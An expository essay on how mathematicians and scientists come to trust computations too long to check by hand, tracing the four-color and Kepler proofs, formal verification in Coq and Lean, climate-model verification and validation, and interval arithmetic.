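# Trust in computations no one can check by hand, from computer-assisted proofs to climate models and computed values

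## What makes a computation impossible to check by hand

Many results in mathematics and science now come from computations too long for anyone to repeat by hand. Some are proofs, and others are simulations, such as those of the climate, in which a computer calculates billions of numbers and keeps only a few. People who use these results can't follow every step themselves, so they need another reason to trust them, and mathematicians and climate scientists have settled on rather different reasons.

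A small puzzle gives an idea of what it is like to follow a proof and check it while reading. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour.

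On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof was written in code for Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it all, and that pace is much too fast to check anything. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) reports that one checking program, written independently of Lean, checked it in under 28 minutes.

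The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof. That was true at the time, but people could still have excellent reasons to believe the theorem.

### Surveyability and epistemic opacity

A proof is surveyable if it is short and clear enough for one competent person to follow from start to finish. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko brought the term into the debate about computers in 1979, when he discussed the four-color theorem. The theorem states that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer that ran for over a month, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017)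 reconstructs Tymoczko's view that traditional proofs have three features: they are convincing, they are surveyable, and they can be written out in formal logic. He thought the four-color proof lacked only surveyability, and he drew a much-disputed conclusion from this about whether mathematicians know the theorem in the way they know others.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking a proof in at a glance, sometimes checking it step by step, and sometimes doing the calculations by hand. They suggest borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Bassler. A proof has local surveyability if a person can check each step, and global surveyability if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A proof can have global surveyability without local surveyability. Suppose a computer tried every arrangement of dominoes in the chessboard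 puzzle. Anyone can see that a complete list of failures would prove the puzzle has no solution, but the list would be too long for anyone to check.

The idea is older than Tymoczko. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces it to Wittgenstein, who asked that people be able to reproduce a proof and recognize that they have reproduced the same one, but not that the proof be short or easy. The four-color computation is an awkward case by this standard too, because anyone with a computer can rerun it but nobody can read through it in the ordinary way.

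*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Haken's estimate that a person could do the computer's work by hand, though less reliably, in about 3,000 hours for one large configuration (a cluster of countries that the proof has to test). That is a year and a half of full-time work, and the proof has well over a thousand configurations, though many are smaller. Checking it by hand is possible in principle, but the work would take longer than a lifetime, and tired people would make too many mistakes.

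Later versions can also be shorter. Five days after Alpöge's release, a group at Anthropic posted a version that Rubinstein puts at about 76,000 lines. Prose versions have taken longer to appear. Rubinstein's working guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive a central arithmetic bound.

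The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls the corresponding idea for simulations epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them, given the kind of creature that person is. Durán and Formanek (2018) quote both definitions in *Grounds for trust* and identify two ways a process can be opaque. The steps may go by too fast or vanish from memory before anyone can see them, or a person may have every step and still be unable to check them all. A programmer who understands a processor's circuits and writes a machine-code program to print "hello world" can follow and check every step, so that program is not opaque to the programmer.

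Their formal definition joins the two failures with "and", which cannot be quite right, and "or" fits their discussion better. The Lean proof is surely opaque to its readers, even though access is complete and anyone can download every line.

The two notions overlap, but surveyability is a property of a text, judged against a competent reader, while opacity is a relation between a process and a particular person at a particular time. A process can become less opaque to someone as they learn more. For example, a three-line program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion has a surveyable text, but its run is opaque because nobody will look at a billion running totals. Yet anyone who remembers the formula n(n + 1)/2 can confirm the answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in a minute. Opacity hardly matters when there is such a shortcut for checking the output.

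Appel gave his critics a similar answer. Secco and Pereira quote him as expecting most mathematicians with some computing background to be satisfied with a copy of the program, a way to confirm the inputs, and evidence that the program ran to completion. On that view, mathematicians have to survey the program but not each step of its run.

Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, does not accept that opacity is unavoidable. He regards it as a symptom of poor software engineering, since well-built programs come in modules that people can inspect and correct one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from those who work on the next. They seem to have the stronger argument, since modules make errors easier to find but do not shorten the run.

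### Four links where an answer can fail

There are four steps between wanting to know something and believing a computer's answer. First, someone has a question. Someone then turns it into a specification, the exact statement of what the computation must compute or prove. In the third step, execution, a machine carries out the work. Finally, someone reads the output and takes it as an answer.

Someone can ask the wrong question from the start. For example, a school has two classes, one of 10 pupils and one of 50. A parent worried about crowding asks for the average class size and is correctly told that it is 30. But most pupils are in the larger class, so the class size averaged over pupils is about 43, which is the number the parent wanted.

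Specifications tend to fail by leaving something out. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting routine and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list always meets that specification. The specification omits a requirement everyone assumed, that the output must contain the same items as the input.

A program can fail in execution when it averages 1,500,000,000 and 1,600,000,000, even though the formula (a + b)/2 and the specification are both correct. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The sum exceeds that limit and wraps round to a negative number, so the program reports an average of −597,483,648. The error is obvious here, but the same code works correctly with smaller inputs, which is how tests miss such errors.

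The last place an error can enter is the reader's interpretation of the output. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that tests those forty cases correctly reports no exceptions. A reader who concludes that the expression always gives a prime is wrong, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Checking one part of a result does not check the others. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of the statement and the validity of the proof as separate matters. It helped that the statement was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

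### What "verification" means to logicians and to modellers

A formal proof is a proof in a logical language so exact that a machine can check every step. From "if p then q" and "p", for example, one may write down "q", and a checker only has to confirm that the symbols match the pattern, whatever p and q mean. Software for writing and checking these proofs, such as Lean, is called a proof assistant. Because each step is tiny, formal proofs can be very long. *What is a proof?* (2019) mentions a machine-made one of about 200 terabytes. The same paper argues that mathematicians should pair formal proofs with ordinary ones whenever they can, since people read ordinary proofs for insight but routinely miss errors in them.

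Logicians apply the same method to programs. To them, verifying a program means proving that it meets its specification on every input the specification allows. John McCarthy, one of the founders of computer science, had this in mind in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) about the four-color theorem. He wanted a single run of a program that someone had proved would answer yes only if the theorem was true. Such a program could still fail to answer yes to a true theorem.

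This kind of verification gives the strongest possible guarantee, but only that a program meets its specification. A logician could prove this beyond doubt for the routine with the empty list.

People who build simulations use "verification" in a weaker sense. Code verification means checking that a program solves the equations it was written to solve, and modellers mostly do it by testing. Suppose a cup of coffee starts 60 degrees above room temperature and cools at a rate per minute equal to a tenth of the remaining difference. That equation has an exact solution, which puts the coffee 22.1 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes. A simple program that advances in one-minute steps gives 20.9, and with half-minute steps it gives 21.5. Halving the step has roughly halved the error, as theory predicts for this method, and a modeller would count that as good evidence that the code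 is sound. But the tests cover only a few cases, and they would miss a bug that appears only when the drink starts colder than the room.

Validation, by contrast, checks the model's results against observations of the thing it represents. In the cup example, someone measures the temperature with a thermometer. If it reads 30 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes and the model gave a different figure, the code may be faultless and the equation wrong, perhaps because the cup has a lid. Two errors may also partly cancel, so that a bad program with a bad equation gives a result close to the measured temperature. Validation tests the specification and the execution together, so a mismatch does not show which of them is wrong.

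A climate scientist who says a model has been verified is claiming much less than a logician who says the same of a program. But formal proof cannot replace checking a climate model against temperature measurements.

### A theorem, a climate projection and a computed value

Theorems and climate projections are among the outputs that call for this kind of trust. A theorem, the most familiar kind, is a statement that follows from accepted axioms. A climate projection is a model's estimate of how the climate will change if greenhouse gas emissions follow an assumed path. Because the estimate depends on that assumption, reading it as a plain forecast is a failure of the fourth link.

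The third kind, a computed value, is a verdict about what matters or what should be done, produced by a computation meant to find the result of idealized reflection. People revise what they care about when they learn a fact, think for longer, or notice that two of their convictions clash. A resident who opposes a new clinic because she expects it to double the traffic on her street may drop the objection once she has seen the traffic counts. Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process that carries this revision much further, in which people think about what they value for longer, with better information and fewer errors. Its result would be the view the resident would hold after all such corrections, including the many she will never have the time or the facts to make. Philosophers can use the idea to distinguish what someone happens to want today from what that person would stand by.

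| Link | Theorem | Climate projection | Computed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the conjecture true? | How will the climate change? | What matters, or what should people do? |
| Specification | A formal statement and a set of axioms | Equations, simplified formulas for clouds and the like, and a path of emissions | An exact description of the reflection and of whose reflection it is |
| Execution | Finding and checking the proof | Running the model's code | Working out or estimating where the reflection would end |
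| Reading | The statement follows from the axioms | This much change, if emissions take this path | The verdict people would reach, if the description is right |

Whoever writes the specification in the last column must decide how long the people think, what information they get, and what counts as an error in thinking about values, where no answer key exists. They must also decide what to do when two people reflect under the same ideal conditions and still disagree. The Riemann hypothesis posed no such difficulty, since mathematicians had agreed on what it meant long before anyone formalized it in Lean.

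## How the four-color theorem was reduced to cases and rechecked

Mathematicians agreed on what the four-color theorem meant long before anyone proved it, just as they agree on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colors for a map of the counties of England, and he asked whether four are enough for every flat map. Countries that share a border must have different colors, but countries that touch only at a point may have the same one. Checking maps one at a time can't prove that four colors are always enough, because there are infinitely many maps.

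Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem was the first proof of a major theorem to use a computer, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Mathematicians have had fifty years to check it. Before 1976, they had already had bad experiences with proofs of the theorem made without computers.

### Kempe's mistake

In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. He supposed that some map needs a fifth color. Of all such maps, one must have the fewest countries, and mathematicians call it a minimal counterexample. Every smaller map has a four-coloring, and Kempe tried to use this to color the minimal counterexample with four colors, which would be a contradiction.

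The argument is easier to follow if we replace each country with a point, called a vertex, and draw a line between two vertices whenever their countries share a border. Extra lines can only make the coloring harder, so we can keep adding them until they divide the whole plane into triangles, counting the region outside as one. The result, called a triangulation, always has a vertex of degree five or less, where the degree is the number of lines at that vertex.

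Kempe removed such a vertex, four-colored the rest and then tried to put the vertex back. If its neighbors use only three colors, it can take the fourth. If it has four neighbors, colored red, green, blue and yellow in order around it, one of those colors must be freed. The red neighbor and every vertex connected to it by a path of red and blue vertices form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping the chain's two colors never gives adjacent vertices the same color. If the blue neighbor is outside the chain, the swap turns the red neighbor blue and frees red. If it is inside, a red-and-blue path joins the two neighbors and separates the green neighbor from the yellow one. A green-and-yellow swap that starts at the green neighbor then can't reach the yellow one, so it frees green.

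When the uncolored vertex has five neighbors, the hard case has them colored red, green, blue, green and yellow in that order, and Kempe needed two swaps. A red-and-blue path separates the first green neighbor from the yellow one, so a green-and-yellow swap can turn that green neighbor yellow. A blue-and-yellow path separates the other green neighbor from the red one, so a green-and-red swap can turn it red. Together, the swaps seem to free green for the uncolored vertex. But the two paths can cross at a blue vertex, and then the green-and-yellow swap may recolor part of the blue-and-yellow path. The green-and-red swap can then cross that path, reach the red neighbor and turn it green.

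Percy Heawood published this flaw in Kempe's proof in 1890, eleven years after the proof appeared. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, notes that Heawood still rescued a proof that five colors are enough. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, mentions another failed proof, which P. G. Tait published in 1880. Julius Petersen pointed out a gap in it eleven years later.

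A person could read and check all of Kempe's proof, and its mistake takes only a paragraph to explain. Heawood eventually found the flaw by reading the proof, but mathematicians had already accepted it for a decade, so their acceptance was poor evidence that the proof was right.

### From infinitely many maps to a finite list

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but changed his list of cases. Kempe's list consisted of single vertices with five or fewer neighbors, and his proof failed for vertices with exactly five. Appel and Haken replaced his list with larger clusters of vertices, called configurations, in which the degree of every vertex is fixed.

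A configuration is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every minimal counterexample must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

In 1913, George Birkhoff found an important reducible configuration, a diamond of four degree-five vertices surrounded by a ring of six vertices. If the diamond is removed and the rest is four-colored, the ring can be colored in 31 ways, apart from renaming colors. Sixteen of these colorings extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps turn each of the other fifteen into one that does. The argument avoids Kempe's mistake because, after each swap, it covers every way the chains could then run.

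The work grows quickly with the size of the ring. A ring of 14, the largest that Appel and Haken needed, has 199,291 colorings. Where swaps alone were not enough, they could often replace the configuration with a smaller cluster before coloring the map, which left fewer ring colorings to check.

### The charge calculation

The remaining step is to show that a set is unavoidable. Heinrich Heesch, who had worked on the problem since the 1930s, invented a method for this that Haken named discharging. The method begins by giving each vertex of a triangulation a charge of 6 minus its degree. A vertex of degree 5 gets +1, one of degree 6 gets 0, and one of degree 9 gets −3.

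The charges always add up to 12. Let the triangulation have V vertices, E edges and F triangles, including the outer one. Euler's formula is

V − E + F = 2.

Every triangle has three sides and every edge belongs to two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Putting F = 2E/3 into Euler's formula gives V − E/3 = 2, or E = 3V − 6. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees add up to 2E, and the total charge is

6V − 2E = 6V − 2(3V − 6) = 12.

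The icosahedron, for example, has twelve vertices of degree 5, each with a charge of 1. A positive total also means some vertex has degree below 6, the fact Kempe relied on.

The next step is to move charge between nearby vertices by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so at least one vertex must end with positive charge. The list is unavoidable if every vertex that could end with positive charge has a configuration from the list near it.

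Wilson illustrates this with a result that Paul Wernicke found in 1904. If every vertex in a triangulation has degree at least 5, some vertex of degree 5 is next to another vertex of degree 5 or 6. If there were no such pair, all neighbors of a degree-5 vertex would have degree 7 or more. Each degree-5 vertex sends a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbors, which leaves it with zero. Degree-6 vertices stay at zero. A degree-7 vertex starts at −1, so it would need at least six neighbors of degree 5 to end above zero. But its seven neighbors form a ring, so two of those six would be next to each other, which the assumption rules out. A degree-8 vertex starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and vertices of higher degree end with even less charge. No vertex would therefore end with positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12, so the pair must exist.

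Appel and Haken's argument has the same form, with 487 rules. Whenever a vertex could still end with positive charge, they either looked for a nearby configuration that was likely to be reducible or changed the rules.

### What people checked and what the computer checked

Appel and Haken had a program for the discharging, but late in 1975 they found that charge was getting stuck behind barriers of degree-6 vertices. Letting charge jump over these barriers would have meant rewriting the program from scratch, so they did the final version of the discharging by hand. With help from Haken's daughter Dorothea, they examined about 10,000 neighborhoods of vertices with positive charge.

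Appel and a graduate student, John Koch, wrote programs that tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. The tests took about 1,200 hours of computer time. If a configuration needed more than 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 minutes on a faster one, they dropped it and found a substitute.

Published accounts give different numbers of configurations. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. Appel and Haken then removed duplicates and configurations that were redundant because they contained smaller ones on the list. This left 1,482 in the published version of 1977, and they later reduced the number to 1,405. Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* gives 1,834 without an explanation. That number is probably a count from partway through the removals, since it lies between the preprint's count and the published one. Thomas gives 1,476, which looks like the published set after a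 few more deletions.

The theorem doesn't depend on any of these numbers, since any unavoidable set of reducible configurations is enough to prove it. A smaller set isn't always better. Appel saw no sense in replacing twelve configurations that take five minutes with one that takes two hours.

### Errors in the part done by hand

Appel was due to leave for France in late July 1976, which left the two men only five weeks to check everything, so they enlisted their children. Laurel Appel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typos, and she corrected all but fifty herself. Fixing the rest took five days.

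Haken found this reassuring. He and Appel reasoned that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, they could easily replace it, so no single bad one could invalidate the proof. This is a good argument about faulty configurations, but it is weaker for the discharging, where everyone might overlook a neighborhood and so not know to repair it.

The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* chose two referees who had worked on the problem. Frank Allaire checked the reducibility part, and Jean Mayer checked the discharging. Appel spent much of his sabbatical in Montpellier going through the details with Mayer step by step. Few papers get that much attention, but Mayer's check was not independent, because Appel had co-written the paper.

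The best-known error was in the part of the proof that people had done, although much of the early suspicion fell on the computer. In Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the mathematician Ellen Gethner recalls people asking what would happen if a power surge made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered.

Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student at RWTH Aachen, examined the discharging for his master's thesis and got through about 40 percent of it in the year he had. The online archive Celebratio Mathematica says he found an error in the procedure, and Wilson reports that Haken needed two weeks to correct it. By the early 1980s a rumor had spread that the whole proof was wrong. The editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to respond, and their 1986 article explained the error and the method. A 1989 book corrected all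 the mistakes found by then.

Wilson lists Schmidt's find, a drawing error in one configuration, and a few misprints, and knows of no other significant error. That is a good record for a proof of this length, but if mistakes like Schmidt's were equally common in the 60 percent he did not check, we would expect one or two more there. Few people were looking for errors. Thomas quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. They added that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail".

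### A shorter proof and independent programs

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas decided to find out for themselves whether the theorem was true. They write in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996) that they began by reading Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. To test reducibility, they would have had to write a lot of software and type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs (other counts differ). They had more doubts about the discharging, which as far as they knew nobody had independently checked in full.

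They spent a year on their own proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The case analysis for the discharging still fills about 13,000 lines, but they wrote it in a formal language so that a program could check it in about 20 minutes. This gave the computer a larger role than in the earlier proof, whose reliance on a computer had raised doubts. Testing the 633 configurations took about three hours on a workstation of the time.

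They also made it much easier for others to repeat the work. The group tested reducibility with two separate programs and compared some of the intermediate numbers. They put their programs and data online. Two of Thomas's students then checked the results. Tom Fowler verified the reducibility part, and Christopher Carl Heckman wrote a new program for the discharging part in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar, confirmed both parts with his own programs.

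Robertson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved that their compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, was correct, or that the hardware never failed. But their programs use only whole numbers, so rounding can't cause errors. They also thought a person checking as many cases was far more likely to make a mistake than every machine and compiler was to make exactly the same one. This seems right, but it doesn't account for mistakes by the people who write the programs.

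### What rerunning cannot catch

In 1971, a new computation overturned an apparent proof of the four-color theorem. Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had proved that the theorem would follow if one configuration, the "horseshoe", was reducible. Heesch recognized it from his list of reducible configurations, and rumors of a proof began to spread. Shimamoto was cautious and asked for a new test. A 26-hour computer run showed that the horseshoe was not reducible in the required sense.

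Repeating a computation can reveal different errors depending on what changes between runs. Running the same program again with the same input can expose a passing hardware fault, such as Gethner's surge of electricity. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, calls this weak evidence because it can't reveal programming errors, the most common cause of trouble. A program that someone else has written from scratch, like Heckman's, is better at exposing those errors, but it starts from the same mathematics and would share any mistake in it.

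If someone had programmed Kempe's proof, the program would have gone through the colorings around a vertex of degree 5, applied his two swaps wherever one was not enough, and reported that a color is always free. It would have given this answer on every computer. A student who wrote a second program from Kempe's paper, in another language, would have gotten the same answer, because the mistake is in the rule and both programs follow it correctly. Two teams computing a value from the same faulty description of idealized reflection could likewise agree perfectly on what people would conclude.

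A different proof is a more demanding test. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, proves the theorem with 2,822 configurations that, like Birkhoff's diamond, are reducible by Kempe swaps alone. The proofs by Appel and Haken and by the Robertson group sometimes replace a configuration with a smaller cluster, which requires an extra argument that the replacement leaves a proper map. A flaw in that argument would not affect Steinberger's proof. But all three proofs use Kempe chains and the discharging method, so a mistake in either would affect them all.

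### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, checked this shared mathematics directly. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the Robertson group's code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether his specification for the code was right. He decided that the only way to find out was to formalize the entire proof of the theorem, which he finished in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

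A single configuration with a ring of 14 leads to about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 configurations are that size, so writing out every case of every reducibility test as a formal proof would have been infeasible. Gonthier instead wrote a program inside Coq that tests a configuration, and proved that whenever the program returns yes, the configuration is reducible. He then only had to run it on each configuration. If he had tried this with Kempe's two swaps, he would have failed to prove the program correct, before running it on anything.

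Gonthier also had to fill in steps that earlier authors had left to readers. The Robertson group had treated vertices of degree 5 and 6 by hand, and he wrote formal arguments for them. Their code relied on a folklore result to show that a configuration fits properly into the surrounding map, and he replaced this with a simpler test and a proof that the test is sufficient. His article mentions no error in their proof. He found the computation easier to formalize than the mathematics around it. The reducibility part took a few months of part-time work, and the graph theory took a few years.

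The formal proof is about 60,000 lines long by Wilson's count, but a skeptic mainly needs to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, to be sure that Coq has checked the right thing. Gonthier's first version of the statement depended on about 5,000 lines of technical definitions. He then proved a version about ordinary regions of the plane, which needs about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines about real numbers. The skeptic must also trust the part of Coq that checks the proof, and the computer it runs on. Toft and Jensen point out in *Problem 2.1* that the checker is general software, not designed for the four-color theorem. Other people's proofs therefore test it as well.

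### A new proof in 2026

Formal proof has not become routine even for this theorem. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200 configurations to prove that the number of places where one can simplify a triangulation grows in proportion to its size. Earlier proofs show only that there is at least one such place. The new result lets a program simplify many places at once and color large maps much faster. The code is public, and all the checks run within a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores.

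The group did not produce a formal proof. They say this would require a proof system with an accepted formal account of the programming language C++, and that their computation is much larger than Gonthier's. The point about C++ is not entirely convincing, since Gonthier wrote his own program in Coq and did not need a formal account of the original program's language. The size of the computation is probably the greater obstacle. The group ask people to check the mathematics and the code, and to rely on computers only to run the programs. They also had Google's AI model Gemini check the work, but note that this doesn't guarantee the work is correct.

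A bug in the group's code would not affect the four-color theorem, because Gonthier's proof doesn't depend on theirs, but it could affect the stronger result. The group built their list of configurations by running the program, which reported every neighborhood where it found no configuration from the list. They added configurations until it reported no neighborhoods. A bug that made the program skip some neighborhoods would also have ended the search, and anyone who reran the code would get the same result.

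## How the Kepler proof exhausted its referees and was formalized

The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler wrote down in 1611, states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It relied on so much more computation than the proof of the four-color theorem that its referees gave up checking it. Hales then led an eleven-year project to check it with proof assistants.

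The pyramid's pattern repeats in cubes, with a ball centered on each corner and in the middle of each face. The balls touch along the diagonal of a face, so if their radius is 1, the diagonal is 4 long, the side is 2√2 and the cube's volume is 16√2, or about 22.6. An eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball lie inside the cube, which makes four whole balls with a total volume of 16π/3, or about 16.8. The density is therefore π/√18, or about 0.7405. *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 1998) calls the claim that no packing is denser the oldest problem in discrete geometry.

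The conjecture is hard to prove because other arrangements can be denser in places. In his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), Jeffrey Lagarias describes twelve balls placed around another so that the region nearest to the central ball is a regular dodecahedron. The ball fills 0.7547 of that region, which is more than the conjectured maximum. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space without gaps, so a gain in density in one place means a loss nearby. A proof needs a rule for sharing the empty space among neighboring balls so that no ball's share is too small. Lagarias estimates that the rule must account for about 40 balls at a time. Each ball has three coordinates, so the problem has about 120 dimensions, too many for general methods. Hales and Ferguson designed a rule that split the problem into manageable pieces, and they needed 49 pages to describe it.

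### A long text and three computations

In about 300 pages of ordinary mathematics, the proof reduces the conjecture to a question about finitely many balls around a central one, and represents each possible arrangement by a graph that joins balls lying close together. Hales worked out properties that the graph of any counterexample must have, and called graphs with these properties tame. A computer then enumerated just over 5,000 tame graphs.

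The next computation eliminated the graphs one at a time. For each graph, it set up the inequalities that the distances and angles would have to satisfy and showed that they had no solution. Most of these inequalities are nonlinear, so the program replaced the nonlinear terms with new variables. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we write y for x², we get x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4. The last two make x + y at least 6, so there is no solution. Mathematicians call a problem with only linear inequalities like these a linear program, and the original proof used about 100,000 of them.

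The last computation proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities that the rest of the proof relies on. These inequalities have up to six variables, because the six edge lengths of a tetrahedron determine its shape. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, gives the original computing time as about 2,000 hours.

### Four years of refereeing

The *Annals of Mathematics* invited Hales to submit the proof. Its editors had reason to be careful because Wu-Yi Hsiang had announced a proof in 1990 in which reviewers for the *Annals* found difficulties. Hsiang then took it to another journal, which published a revised version about a year after receiving it. Hales published counterexamples to Hsiang's work in 1994, and most of the field eventually sided with Hales.

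A panel of twelve experts began work on the new proof in 1999. Rachel Thomas (2004) reports in *Welcome to the maths lab* that Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, had hoped a complete verification would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs. After four years the panel stopped. Its head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. "We failed," MacPherson told a meeting at the Royal Society. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, a critical retrospective that he posted in 2024, writes that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

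In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) quote the editors who eventually published the full proof as saying that most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University. The reviewers checked specific assertions in detail and found each one they tested to be essentially correct.

Spot checks like these are good evidence that a method works but weaker evidence that any single case is right. If the referees had picked 1,000 of the 100,000 linear programs at random and found no mistakes, they could have been about 95% sure that fewer than 0.3% were wrong. That would still allow almost 300 wrong ones, and a single wrongly eliminated graph could hide a counterexample.

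The code was the hardest part to check. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson had written another 137,000 in C, much of it copied from one place to another. The Robertson group's programs for the four-color theorem had fewer than 3,000 lines. Hales and Ferguson had tuned their programs for speed, often without comments explaining how. The text cites one calculation as CALC-821707685, but searching for that label on the website with the code finds nothing. The referees only glanced at the 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs, although a graph missing from that list would have left the proof incomplete. MacPherson wondered in a letter to Hales whether the panel could have finished with a clearer manuscript, which might have helped with the text but hardly with the code.

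According to the University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof*, the *Annals* published an abridged version in November 2005, and another journal published the full proof the next year. In March 2005, Dana Mackenzie had written in *Science* that the *Annals* was adding a disclaimer. Hales's retrospective mentions only a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, which the editors issued at the time of publication.

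Under the policy on the journal's *Editorial Board* page, referees check the human part of a proof in the traditional way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Instead they look at what the authors did to prevent errors, such as using interval arithmetic to deal with rounding, redundant calculations to catch computer faults, and "surveyable" code, meaning that an interested person can readily check that it does essentially what the authors claim. Appel had similarly wanted his critics to survey the program but not its run.

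Hales and Ferguson did well on two of these points. They used interval arithmetic, and each wrote his own program for the inequalities so that they could compare results. But their code was hardly surveyable.

Rachel Thomas says the policy treats computer proofs like experiments, which referees accept if they meet certain standards and others can try to replicate. That seems fair for most of the methods the editors list. Interval arithmetic is different, because a correct program that uses it proves its result.

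### How interval arithmetic proves an inequality

Testing a function at a million points between 0 and 1 doesn't show how it behaves between them, and computers round most of the numbers they work with. Interval arithmetic avoids both problems by calculating with ranges. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 3 and 5, then x + y is between 4 and 7, and x − y is between −4 and −1. When an endpoint has too many digits to store, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value stays inside the range.

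Suppose we want to prove that x − x² is less than 0.6 for every x from 0 to 1. Both x and x² lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. An upper bound of 1 is too loose to prove the claim, so we cut the interval in half and bound the difference on each half, cutting again wherever the bound is still too loose.

| Range of x | Range of x² | Bound on x − x² | Proves it is below 0.6? |
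|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.75 | No |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5625 | −0.0625 to 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5625 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.4375 | Yes |

The three pieces marked "yes" cover the whole interval, so the inequality holds at all of its infinitely many points. The largest value of x − x² is only 0.25, but the bounds are looser because the method treats x and x² as unrelated and so allows x = 1 together with x² = 0. For the same reason, it would put x − x between −1 and 1, even though the answer is always zero.

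Splitting gets expensive with more variables. If we halve every side of a six-dimensional box we get 64 smaller boxes, and if we do it again we get 4,096. The programs for the Kepler proof therefore used calculus to get better bounds before they split anything. Hales, Adams and colleagues illustrate this with x − arctan x for x from 1 to 2. Plain interval arithmetic puts it between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't even show that it is positive. But its value at the midpoint, 1.5, is between 0.517 and 0.518. The slope there is at most 0.693, and the second derivative is never more than 0.5 in size. No point is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so the function can differ from its midpoint value by at most

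0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.409.

This puts it between 0.108 and 0.927, and it is positive without any splitting.

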